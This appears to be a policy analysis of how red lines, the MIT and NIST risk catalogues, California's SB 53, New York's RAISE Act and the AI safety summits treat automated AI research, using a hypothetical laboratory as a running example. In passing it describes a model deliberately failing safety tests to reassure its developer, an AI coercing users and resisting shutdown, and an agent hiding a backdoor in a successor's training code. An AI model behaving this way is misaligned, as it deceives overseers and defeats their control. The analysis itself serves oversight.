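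Tying the line to a scale like Epoch AI's would make it clearer. A regulator could, for example, prohibit level 5 work, in which people have little or no involvement, on models as capable as the one doing the research. The example laboratory would then know that its current research, at level 4, was allowed. Assessors might still disagree about the level, but they could check it against something observable.

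Verification is the other main difficulty. IDAIS put the burden of proof on developers, which is reasonable because they have the systems and the data, but they may be unable to meet it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Since some models behave differently when they recognise a test, a model that could build its own successor might deliberately fail the laboratory's isolated test and falsely reassure the laboratory.

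On a strict interpretation, a developer might have to stop work on highly capable models until tests improve. Some supporters of the red lines would welcome that. A government that didn't intend such a halt would have to accept weaker evidence, such as strict limits on what the model can access.

Hardware offers a partial solution. The 2026 Singapore edition describes mechanisms built into chips that could confirm who is running what, where and on how much computing power, without revealing a company's secrets. Countries could use them to check that others are complying with an agreement. They would be most useful for detecting an unregistered training run or enforcing a limit on computing. Checking whether a person had read an agent's code before approving it would depend on records and inspections, which a company can falsify more easily than data from a trusted chip.

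Neither objection rules out red lines in general. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping publicly agreed at a meeting with Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. That line is hard to verify too, but it concerns one kind of decision that every government recognises. AI research, by contrast, consists of thousands of small decisions, and companies have good commercial reasons to hand a few more of them to AI each month.

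### Uptake by governments

*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the Beijing statement when the scientists presented it to them. Their enthusiasm did not commit them to anything, and the account is likely to be generous because it comes from FAR.AI, whose chief executive signed the statement. Supporters also took the idea to the governments' AI summit in Seoul, where the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, spoke of an "urgent need" to agree on red lines.

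According to MIRI, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI later wrote that AI shows a "self-accelerating trend" that includes recursive self-improvement. This is official recognition of the concern, but not a commitment to forbid anything.

The Singapore Consensus has the closest connection to a government. Singapore organised both meetings, and staff of its Infocomm Media Development Authority helped to write both editions. Officials from several other governments contributed as individuals. The measurements the Consensus recommends therefore have a reasonable chance of reaching people who could ask companies for them, but the officials' involvement does not oblige their governments to adopt its research priorities.

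A week after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, US Representative Josh Gottheimer backed it in his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) and called for clear, mandatory rules for AI. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI went further, arguing in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) that coordinated efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

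The state lawmakers urged the companies to work together. The companies' employees had asked the US government for help because they didn't think the companies could manage it alone.

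## Risk catalogues: the MIT AI Risk Repository and the NIST generative AI profile

Risk catalogues try to list all the dangers of AI so that companies and auditors can check their own work against the list. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain the AI Risk Repository, which gathers risks from existing classifications. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its own list for generative AI in 2024. Neither catalogue places duties on anyone. The Repository includes AI development as one of eight dangerous capabilities in a single entry, and NIST's list of twelve risks doesn't include it.

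### How the Repository works

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to find every broad classification of AI risks. Their searches returned 17,288 records, of which 43 qualified, and experts' recommendations up to December 2025 added another 31. The March 2026 version draws on these 74 documents, from which the team extracted 1,725 risks in their original wording.

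The team then sorted the risks in two ways. The first scheme, the Causal Taxonomy, has three questions with one answer each:

- Who causes the risk: a human, an AI system, or "other", which covers interactions between the two and unclear cases?
- Is it an expected result of pursuing a goal, an unexpected one, or unclear?
- Does it occur before deployment, after deployment, or at both stages or an unspecified time?

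The second scheme, the Domain Taxonomy, sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. It has 24 subdomains in seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and AI system safety. The team could classify about 87% of the risks this way. The rest were too vague or didn't meet the team's definition of a risk.

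Slattery and colleagues adapted both schemes from earlier ones. They based the domains on a 2022 list of language model risks, adding a seventh domain because the list had no category for AI safety failures. They based the causal questions on Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of ways AI could become dangerous, one of which was recursive self-improvement. The revised questions are more general, and none of the answers mentions recursive self-improvement.

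### Where the Repository puts AI development

The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes its definitions on the page *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. Subdomain 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers capabilities that increase a system's potential to cause mass harm. These include "AI development", deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, cyber-offence, situational awareness and self-proliferation. The paper's longer description is that AI systems may learn to build dangerous new models or make existing ones more destructive. This description is narrower than research automation, which is mostly ordinary engineering on models that nobody intends to be dangerous.

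Subdomain 7.1 covers AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. It also includes self-improvement, since a misaligned system might persuade or coerce users into giving it resources, then use them to improve itself and resist being shut down. Subdomain 7.1 is the closest match to "loss of control", which has no subdomain of its own. But Slattery and colleagues also report a view in the literature that dangerous capabilities alone might be enough for people to lose control of a system, in which case 7.2 would also count as loss of control.

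### Coding the example laboratory

The Repository's coders work from written descriptions of risks, so someone would first have to describe the example laboratory's situation. A fair description might be that a company lets AI lead a quarter of its research, and its capabilities now advance twice as fast as before.

The coder must first decide who causes the risk. Managers chose to automate the research, which suggests "human", but agents do much of the work, which suggests "AI". Since a person supervises and approves everything the agents lead, "other" is probably the most accurate answer. It is also the least informative, because it groups the laboratory's risk with every risk whose cause was unclear.

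How a coder classifies intent depends on what they think the risk is. The managers wanted faster progress and got it, so the speed itself was an expected result, but safety work falling behind presumably wasn't.

The timing category depends partly on how deployment is defined. Slattery and colleagues count a model as deployed when end users have it, not just developers. The laboratory's model works every day, but only inside the company, so its risks are pre-deployment. The International AI Safety Report would count the same model as deployed. If the coder expects the harm to come from a successor that the laboratory later sells, the timing category changes to "other".

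These choices put the laboratory in different parts of the database. Unintentional, human-caused risks before deployment make up 3% of entries, and entries coded "other" on all three questions make up 8%. The most common combination, at 18%, is deliberate action by people after deployment. Only 13% of coded risks occur before deployment, and Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to later stages "may blind us to threats from development itself".

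The coder then picks a subdomain. Slattery and colleagues accept that the domains overlap, but their coders put each risk in the single most relevant one. At least five are plausible:

| Subdomain | What fits the laboratory | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 Dangerous capabilities | Its model can do AI development | The entry concerns what a model can do, and leaves out how much a company uses it |
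| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | Its agents have access that a misaligned system could exploit | It has observed no misaligned behaviour |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | It is developing AI rapidly | The definition concerns a race that leads to unsafe releases, and it has released nothing |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Oversight may not keep up with its progress | The failure would be mainly the regulators' |
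| 5.2 Loss of human agency | Staff hand research decisions to AI | A person still approves everything AI leads |

Most coders would probably choose 7.2, because only its definition mentions AI development. But that category doesn't capture the two facts that make the laboratory unusual, the share of research that AI leads and the doubled pace. A coder could avoid this by splitting the situation into two risks, with the model's research ability under 7.2 and the pace under 6.5. However, the Repository doesn't record interactions between risks, so a reader of the two entries wouldn't know that one might cause the other.

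Different coders might well disagree about these classifications. A single reviewer coded each risk in the database, with discussion where necessary, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would classify new risks consistently.

### The origin of the capability list

The list in 7.2 comes largely from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). Its 21 authors included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Yoshua Bengio. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* lists nine dangerous capabilities, and the Repository's definition repeats eight of them. The ninth, long-horizon planning, appears in the longer description as strategic planning.

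Shevlane and colleagues described AI development in three parts. A model might build new AI systems from scratch, including dangerous ones. It might adapt existing models to perform better on tasks relevant to extreme risks. Or it might, as an assistant, "significantly improve the productivity" of people building AI with both civilian and harmful uses. The third part is close to research automation as companies practise it today, and the example laboratory's model arguably fits it. The Repository's longer description keeps only the idea of building or altering models.

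The paper's purpose helps to explain why it lists AI development as a capability. Shevlane and colleagues proposed two sets of tests for individual models, one to find out what a model can do and another to find out whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. An evaluator can give a model a training task and see whether it succeeds, but no such test shows how fast a whole industry will move once every company has that model. They deliberately left out "structural risks", which depend heavily on social, political and economic forces, because model tests reveal less about them. An industry-wide acceleration of research looks much more like a structural risk than a skill, so its omission reflects the paper's scope and not a ranking below the nine capabilities.

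Shevlane and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Extreme harm means something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rule makes the laboratory's clean record less reassuring. The ability to do AI research probably wouldn't be enough to cause such harm on its own. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest cases to combine several capabilities, and a model that could both improve itself and copy itself onto other computers would be much more worrying.

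The EU code's list of risk sources and both editions of the Singapore Consensus kept the idea of AI research as a capability of AI models, and several developers have set thresholds for that capability. In 2023 the idea was mostly a warning about future models, but by 2026 some companies were measuring how much of their research AI was doing.

### NIST's twelve risks

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) includes a profile for generative AI, which came out in July of that year. It supplements a general framework from 2023, and organisations use both voluntarily. NIST lists twelve risks that are unique to generative AI or that it makes worse:

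1. information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. confabulation, or false content that a model states confidently
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. data privacy
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias and homogenisation
7. human-AI configuration, such as people relying too much on AI
8. information integrity, including disinformation
9. information security
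10. intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. value chain and component integration, such as poorly vetted data from suppliers

None of these entries covers research automation. Under the EU code, a company can treat its automated research as part of the risk of loss of control, but that risk isn't on this list either.

A few entries would cover particular faults in automated research. Under human-AI configuration, NIST warns of "automation bias", in which people defer too much to automated systems, and notes that it can grow as the technology becomes more reliable. An engineer who approves an agent's changes out of habit is an example. Under harmful bias, NIST describes how a model can deteriorate when its developers train it on too much AI-generated data, which might happen if agents produce the training material. But if a laboratory avoided all these faults and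 doubled its speed again, none of the twelve entries would cover the increase.

NIST says it limited its list to risks with an existing base of evidence and left out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future" systems. Research automation could easily have looked speculative in July 2024. Hugging Face made a similar objection to the EU code's first draft a few months later.

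But NIST didn't apply this rule very strictly. It lists weapons first, although it reports that studies found models gave little help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offers. It also acknowledges that some of the capabilities it describes "lie beyond the reach of existing" tools, and recommends monitoring them. It could have treated AI research the same way. Its passage on hacking links to the paper by Shevlane and colleagues and closely follows the paper's wording on finding and exploiting software flaws, so NIST knew of it. NIST used the paper's entry on cyber-offence but doesn't explain why its own list of twelve risks has no counterpart to the entry on AI development.

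The membership and focus of the working group that advised NIST may partly explain which risks the profile covers. The group concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, disclosing incidents, and tracing where content came from. Many of the profile's suggested actions concern fake images and other misleading content, which were causing visible harm at the time. NIST said future versions would add risks as evidence emerged.

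### Risks with few past cases

Both catalogues look backwards, so they tend to under-represent a risk that has only recently become practical.

The Repository draws its entries from existing risk classifications. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk because they wanted broad classifications. A paper solely about automated AI research, such as Clymer and colleagues', would probably not qualify, however good its evidence. Its findings could enter the database only after someone included them in a wider framework and the MIT team found that framework in one of its twice-yearly reviews. Meanwhile, the database keeps gaining entries on familiar problems from older, broader frameworks.

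The number of entries is a poor guide to a risk's importance because the average framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains and the database doesn't record likelihood or severity. The headline figures are even less useful for research automation. More than three-quarters of the documents discuss the AI safety domain, but this gives little indication of how many mention AI development, which is one capability in one of that domain's six subdomains.

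Rarity doesn't fully explain why research automation has no subdomain, though. Slattery and colleagues gave subdomains to AI welfare, which appears in 3% of frameworks, and to risks from several AI systems interacting, which appear in 7%. They could add one for research automation without changing their method. It would fit awkwardly because it is mainly a cause of other dangers, but so are competitive dynamics and governance failure, which have their own subdomains.

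Records of past incidents have a different weakness, because they include only events that someone notices and reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tracks these incidents separately from predicted risks. The example laboratory has had no such event, and faster research may never produce one that anybody recognises. If an AI-designed attack came two years earlier than it would have otherwise, the tracker would record the attack but not how much earlier it came. Incidents inside a laboratory also stay out of public records unless the company discloses them.

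NIST recommends estimating the likelihood of each harm from sources such as expected use, past use in similar settings and public incident reports. The laboratory would find little past use at this level of automation and no incidents of its own, which could lead it to a low estimate, even though such a short record is weak evidence of safety. It could instead rely on expected use or "other data", which NIST also allows, and choose to include forecasts of its own progress, which NIST doesn't ask for.

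Requiring evidence helps keep out imagined dangers, which would make a catalogue of 1,725 risks even harder to use. But a lack of past cases is reassuring only if people would have noticed them, and outsiders see very little of what happens inside AI companies.

### Who uses the catalogues

Slattery and colleagues suggest that companies use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, and that auditors organise their inspections around the seven domains. Others have begun to build on both catalogues. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a joint project in which MIT researchers sorted more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks they cover and other features. Law firms also follow the Repository. In *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository*, McCarron told readers of the firm Burges Salmon about the nine frameworks MIT added in December 2025.

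The NIST profile is used in compliance work. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches items in the profile with entries in a general catalogue of security and compliance controls. The March 2026 mapping still uses NIST's text from July 2024. A company that builds its checks from such a mapping may never look at the original list or notice which risks it leaves out.

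The main drawback of sharing a subdomain is a loss of detail. A law on AI-designed weapons and a law on automated research could both be labelled 7.2. A policymaker who counted the laws under 7.2 might then conclude that automated research was well covered when every one of them concerned weapons. The database keeps the original wording of each risk, so users can search for AI development directly if they know to look for it.

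The NIST profile's omission of automated AI research has more serious consequences. If the example laboratory followed NIST's suggestions, it would list its internal model in an inventory, test it for weapons and hacking skills, and prepare a plan to halt development if the risks became unacceptable. These precautions are useful, but nothing in the profile's twelve risks would prompt the laboratory to record that AI leads a quarter of its research, or to decide in advance how much its progress could speed up before it halted development.

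## US state laws: catastrophic risk without research automation

California and New York have both passed safety laws for the most capable AI models, and unlike the NIST profile, these laws carry penalties. They share a definition of "catastrophic risk" that lists three ways a model could cause mass harm, and research automation isn't one of them. But California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so a company whose framework sets a threshold for research automation may have to keep to it.

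### The definition and its three routes

Governor Gavin Newsom approved the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) on 29 September 2025. SB 53 covers frontier developers, which are those that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The example laboratory meets both conditions.

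A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

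- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The current text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), repeats California's definition. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

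The words "single incident" exclude harm that is spread out. If faster research contributed to ten separate cyberattacks that each killed 20 people, none would reach the threshold, although 200 people would have died. The definition also excludes most economic disruption. An AI breakthrough that cut the market value of other companies by $100 billion wouldn't count, because California excludes losses in the value of equity.

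One reading of the definition would cover research automation. The definition refers to a developer's use of "a frontier model" and then to an incident involving "a frontier model", and these could be different models. A laboratory's use of its research model could therefore materially contribute to an attack that the model's successor carries out. The laboratory could argue that nobody can foresee what an unbuilt model will do, but this argument weakens as the successor nears completion. Even on this broad reading, the laboratory would be assessing the successor's weapons or hacking skills, and the speed of its research would only be a reason to assess them sooner.

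### The clause about creating other models

Earlier bills in both states came closer to covering research automation. California's *SB 1047*, from 2024, would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a very large model. The protocol would have had to explain how testing addressed the possibility that someone could use the model to "create another covered model" in a way that might cause or enable critical harm. The bill's definition of critical harm also included a general category for other grave harms of comparable severity, which SB 53 lacks.

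SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would also have applied to research inside a company. A developer would have had to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before using it for anything other than training or evaluating it, or complying with the law. Building a successor is not one of those exceptions, so the example laboratory would have needed this assessment before its agents started work.

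New York's bill had a similar clause. The first version of the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), from March 2025, called for tests of whether someone could use a model to "create another foundation model" in a way that would produce critical risk. The version that passed in June, also titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), changed this to another "frontier model", which left out most smaller successors. But it also called for testing whether the result would "increase the risk of critical harm", a phrase that could plausibly cover dangerous models that arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

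| Version | Testing for the creation of other models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Required, for other covered models | Vetoed |
| New York RAISE Act, March 2025 | Required, for other foundation models | Amended |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 | Required, for other frontier models | Signed in December 2025, then replaced |
| California SB 53, July 2025 | Absent | Amended |
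| California SB 53, September 2025 | Absent | Law |
| New York RAISE Act, March 2026 | Absent | Law, effective January 2027 |

These clauses concern what someone could use a model to build, which is narrower than research automation, and they don't mention self-improvement by name. Regulators would not have learned from them how much of its research a company was doing with AI. Still, the clauses would have required developers to test for that ability and document their testing methods.

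New York changed the meaning of "deploy" at the same time. In the June 2025 text, deploying a model included using it, except to develop that model or to evaluate it or other models. The exceptions didn't cover using one model to develop another, so a laboratory's internal research of that kind would have counted as deployment. The developer would have needed a safety protocol first, and could not have gone ahead if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. The 2026 text, like California's law, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. It also removes the prohibition on deploying a model when the risk is unreasonable.

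According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Hochul's memorandum on signing the bill objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", which is a complaint about the bill in general. The clause on creating other models may have disappeared only because New York replaced the bill's whole text with one modelled on California's, which had no such clause.

### The end of "dangerous capabilities"

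SB 53 once had a separate list of dangerous capabilities. *CalCompute* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July version, lists four: expert-level help with weapons, conducting or assisting in a cyberattack, committing serious crimes with limited human intervention, and evading control. AI research was not on this list either, so it was already absent before the bill merged "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" in September.

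The merger made research automation harder to add later. The ability to do AI research fits easily in a list of capabilities, as Shevlane and colleagues showed in 2023, but the final definition describes what a model does in an incident. Running an experiment doesn't itself kill anyone, so AI research would look out of place beside a weapons attack.

Other changes narrowed the definition further. The July version covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final text covers only a single incident. A research programme that gradually becomes unsafe fits "course of conduct" much better than "incident". The July version also counted assisting a person with a cyberattack, whereas the final text covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. However, lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than 50 broadened the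 definition.

The committee's September analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), attributes the narrowing to concerns from the bill's opponents, who included several technology trade groups. Anthropic supported the bill. The analysis also shows that the legislature's staff knew about recursive self-improvement. Its background section describes a future system that creates "its own successor", and adds that some experts doubt this is imminent or even attainable. This passage is part of an account of where the technology is heading, and the later list of risks doesn't include recursive self-improvement. The International AI Safety Report, which the committee cites repeatedly, similarly separated the technology's direction from its risks in its 2026 edition.

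### What a large developer has to do

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it approaches ten subjects. Four of them affect automated research most directly:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the review of its assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally"
- the security of unreleased models against theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders
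- the assessment and management of catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight

California requires a developer to explain its thresholds for weapons or hacking skills, but the developer decides where to set them. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that neither California nor New York clearly requires any particular test.

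A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. New York imposes the same duty, but its Department of Financial Services must approve any other schedule. In both states the duty applies even before a model is publicly released, so the example laboratory can't avoid reporting as it might under the EU's rules.

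The word "any" weakens the duty, because a developer that carried out no assessments in a quarter would have nothing to summarise. It would still need to have and follow a framework explaining how it assesses internal use. How much the state learns therefore depends heavily on how often the developer promised to carry out assessments.

The public learns even less. The July version of SB 53 required developers to publish their internal-use assessments, but the final law requires only confidential summaries, which are exempt from public records requests. Both California's and New York's laws require only this confidential submission, although Gluck writes in a comparison of the two that developers must publish a summary of internal-use risks in their transparency reports. New York's regulator may share the summaries with other government bodies. California's law explicitly allows such sharing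 only for incident and whistleblower reports.

The reason for covering internal use was the risk of deception by AI systems. The committee quotes the state's expert working group, which warned that capable systems may learn to deceive people and get around the mechanisms that keep them safe. This warning is about oversight and does not address the speed of research.

Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states shorten the limit to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. An agent that hid a backdoor in a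 successor's training code could qualify even if engineers caught it before anyone was hurt. Under the EU code, the same event would probably count only as a near miss.

California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, whom New York's law doesn't address. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can also report anonymously within the company and get monthly updates on what it has done in response. SB 53 doesn't extend this protection to an engineer without those responsibilities who thinks research is moving dangerously fast. But it preserves an older California law that protects employees who report legal violations, which would cover the same engineer reporting that the company had broken its published framework.

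### How a company's own threshold becomes law

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If it doesn't comply, California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a developer's voluntary promise can become enforceable.

Suppose the example laboratory's framework promised an outside review once AI led a fifth of its research. With AI leading a quarter of that research, the laboratory would have to get the review. It could face a penalty for skipping it, even though the statute doesn't mention research automation.

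In its defence, the laboratory could argue that its promise about research automation fell outside SB 53's definition of a framework, which is a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. The Attorney General could reply that the laboratory had put the promise in the framework document itself, and that courts must interpret the act liberally. The state would have the better argument if the framework explained how research automation could lead to weapons, crime or loss of control. A cautious company might avoid the dispute by publishing a short framework for the law and a fuller voluntary one, but it would still have to avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk in either.

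How easily the state could enforce a threshold also depends on its wording. The 2025 thresholds that Pistillo collected vary a good deal:

| Threshold in the 2025 frameworks | Difficulty for the state | The example laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a system's ability to accelerate AI research | Agreeing how much acceleration matters | Its model very likely has some of this ability |
| Anthropic: full automation of an entry-level, remote-only researcher's work | Testing the whole job, without human help | Probably below |
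| Anthropic: "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling | Deciding what counts as dramatic | Open to dispute |
| Google DeepMind: progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Choosing a baseline and showing that the model caused the change | Plausibly above |
| Google DeepMind: full automation of any AI research team at comparable cost | Comparing the model with a real team and its budget | Probably below |

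The two thresholds for full automation are the easiest to test, but a company reaches them last. The example laboratory would reach the thresholds for acceleration sooner, but a court would struggle to decide whether a company had breached a promise that depended on the word "dramatic". A developer that wanted to be held to its word would give a number and a baseline year. Unfortunately, making frameworks enforceable gives developers that worry about penalties a reason to stay vague.

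SB 53 also lets a developer weaken or delete a threshold without anyone's permission. The developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. If the laboratory's share of AI-led research approached its limit of a fifth, the laboratory could raise the limit to a half, publish its reasons and continue. The penalty for non-compliance would then apply to the new limit.

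A company can remove a threshold for research automation more easily than one for a danger the law lists. If it removed its threshold for biological weapons, its framework might no longer explain how the company identifies a capability that the law covers, and the Attorney General could object. Removing a threshold for research automation would not create this gap, because the law never required such a threshold. The company would have to publicly explain the removal, which is more than the EU code guarantees, but it might be enough to say that its other thresholds already cover these risks.

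Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, which makes it harder to discover when a company has broken its commitments. SB 1047 and the first draft of New York's law would have required annual audits. The July version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but amendments removed them. Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Without an auditor, California would most likely learn of a broken commitment from an employee or from the company itself.

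### The example laboratory's report to the state

In California, the laboratory must publish a framework, review it every year and submit its summaries. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report for its research model, because nobody outside the company uses the model. In New York, if it develops or operates the model at least partly in the state, it must also file a disclosure statement, which contains nothing about research. According to Gluck, the statement covers the laboratory's owners, offices and contacts, and must be renewed every two years.

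| Fact about the laboratory | What the laws require | What its own framework could add |
|---|---|---|
| It uses the model only internally | A framework that covers internal use, and summaries of any assessment | More frequent or more detailed assessments |
| AI leads a quarter of its research | No figure | A duty to measure the share and respond when it passes a limit |
| Its progress has doubled in speed | No figure | A duty to track the pace and pause or add safeguards |
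| It has observed no misaligned behaviour | No incident report | Regular tests for sabotage |

The definition covers foreseeable risks as well as past events, so the laboratory's clean record does not by itself rule out a catastrophic risk. If the laboratory's agents can reach its computing cluster and unreleased models, a careful assessor would consider whether an agent could evade control and cause mass harm. Human approval makes the second route, unsupervised crime, less likely, but the oversight has to be "meaningful", and the state could dispute whether it is.

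The doubled speed should affect these assessments much as it affects forecasts under the EU code. A danger that once seemed too distant may now be foreseeable, and each quarterly summary now covers what used to be six months of progress. Under these laws, though, the laboratory could keep the same schedule and write a truthful summary without mentioning the acceleration.

A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the laboratory's annual revenue. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and its courts can also order a company to change its practices. For a company racing its competitors, a court order would probably matter more than the penalty.

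### Ways to change the definition

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to advise the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, on whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The requirement doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". The legislature can still amend that definition at any time, but no agency is responsible for considering whether to add a fourth route to it.

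Even so, the advice on those three terms matters for research automation. As the International AI Safety Report warned, better algorithms can bring capable models below a fixed computing threshold. If the laboratory's next model fell below the threshold, the law wouldn't treat it as a frontier model, and the framework wouldn't have to cover it. The Department could recommend a definition based on capabilities instead. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General make this kind of change by regulation, without waiting for the legislature.

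New York's regulator has broader powers. From 2028, it must publish a yearly report with any updates it recommends to any part of the act, which could include the definition of catastrophic risk. It can also make rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that these may include "additional reporting or publication requirements" to promote safety and transparency. The regulator could plausibly use this power to ask for the share of research that AI leads, without calling research automation a catastrophic risk.

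Federal action could replace parts of either approach. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and California may accept compliance with a federal standard for incident reports if it is at least roughly as strict. The Department of Technology must align its recommendations with federal definitions where they fit the act's purposes. A federal definition that included self-improvement could therefore influence which models and companies California covers, but it wouldn't automatically add self-improvement to the state's list of routes to catastrophic risk.

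The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A signatory that ignored its own controls on research agents would break a public promise, and it could also face a penalty if it had written the same controls into its California framework.

### Is the narrow definition a mistake?

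The committee defends the definition with the state working group's test of "marginal risk", which is whether AI models create dangers beyond those society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines. The committee argues that each listed item once required expert knowledge. For example, a search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, but an advanced model can guide that person through making them.

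This test explains why the three routes are on the list, but not why AI research is missing. Designing and training an advanced model takes at least as much expertise as most cyberattacks, and no search engine can do it. A better explanation is Hugging Face's objection to the first draft of the EU code, that research automation is dangerous only through other risks. Lawmakers can reasonably say that they have already covered the harm and don't need to list everything that might lead to it.

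Predictability is another reason for a short list. In IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the AI Alliance Association, an industry group, objected to New York's 2025 bill. It argued that developers can't possibly foresee every harm from their products, and it expected compliance work to distract companies from managing risks. The argument about foresight is overstated, because the bill covered only severe harms caused in listed ways. It is stronger against a category for "dangerous acceleration", because a company can tell whether its model helped with a weapon but would have trouble knowing in advance how much acceleration counts as dangerous.

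Politics was also a reason these laws left out research automation. Newsom vetoed the broader SB 1047, saying California's rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". In 2025, lawmakers could point to experiments in which models deceived people or helped with pathogens, but had far less evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI research. Newsom also said that any effective framework had to keep pace with the technology. OpenAI's and METR's 2026 measurements make the lack of evidence a weaker reason for this omission.

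The narrow definition also fits poorly with one of the law's stated aims. In its findings, the California Legislature says there is a need to "track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and alert policymakers to serious risks. A law with that aim could be expected to cover whether people or AI systems are doing the research. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI argued for coordinated efforts to pace development. They were worried about a danger that California's and New York's definitions leave out.

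Adding research automation to the definition of catastrophic risk as a fourth route would be awkward, because it would still have to cause 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and faster research may never do that in a way anyone could trace. Lawmakers could instead keep the definition and add the share of research that AI leads and the change in the pace of progress to the confidential summaries. The example laboratory already has both figures. It would not have to prove that either figure was at a safe level, and the state would no longer depend on the laboratory's own framework to learn them.

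## The safety summits, the United Kingdom and China

Governments have also responded to advanced AI with summits, research institutes and voluntary frameworks. At the early summits, countries agreed that people might lose control of AI systems but did not mention automated AI research. Britain's AI Security Institute studies it, mostly as a loss-of-control risk. China's national framework has no separate category for it, but a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai tests for it as a separate risk.

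### The summit declarations

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, met with the European Union at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern, and doesn't mention AI systems that improve themselves or build other systems.

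The countries did say that the "rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI", along with accelerating investment, made it urgent to understand the risks. But they took the pace of progress as given and didn't consider that AI might come to determine it.

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU went into more detail at the AI Seoul Summit the following May. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to evade human oversight, including through deception and "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". China, which had joined the Bletchley declaration, did not join this statement.

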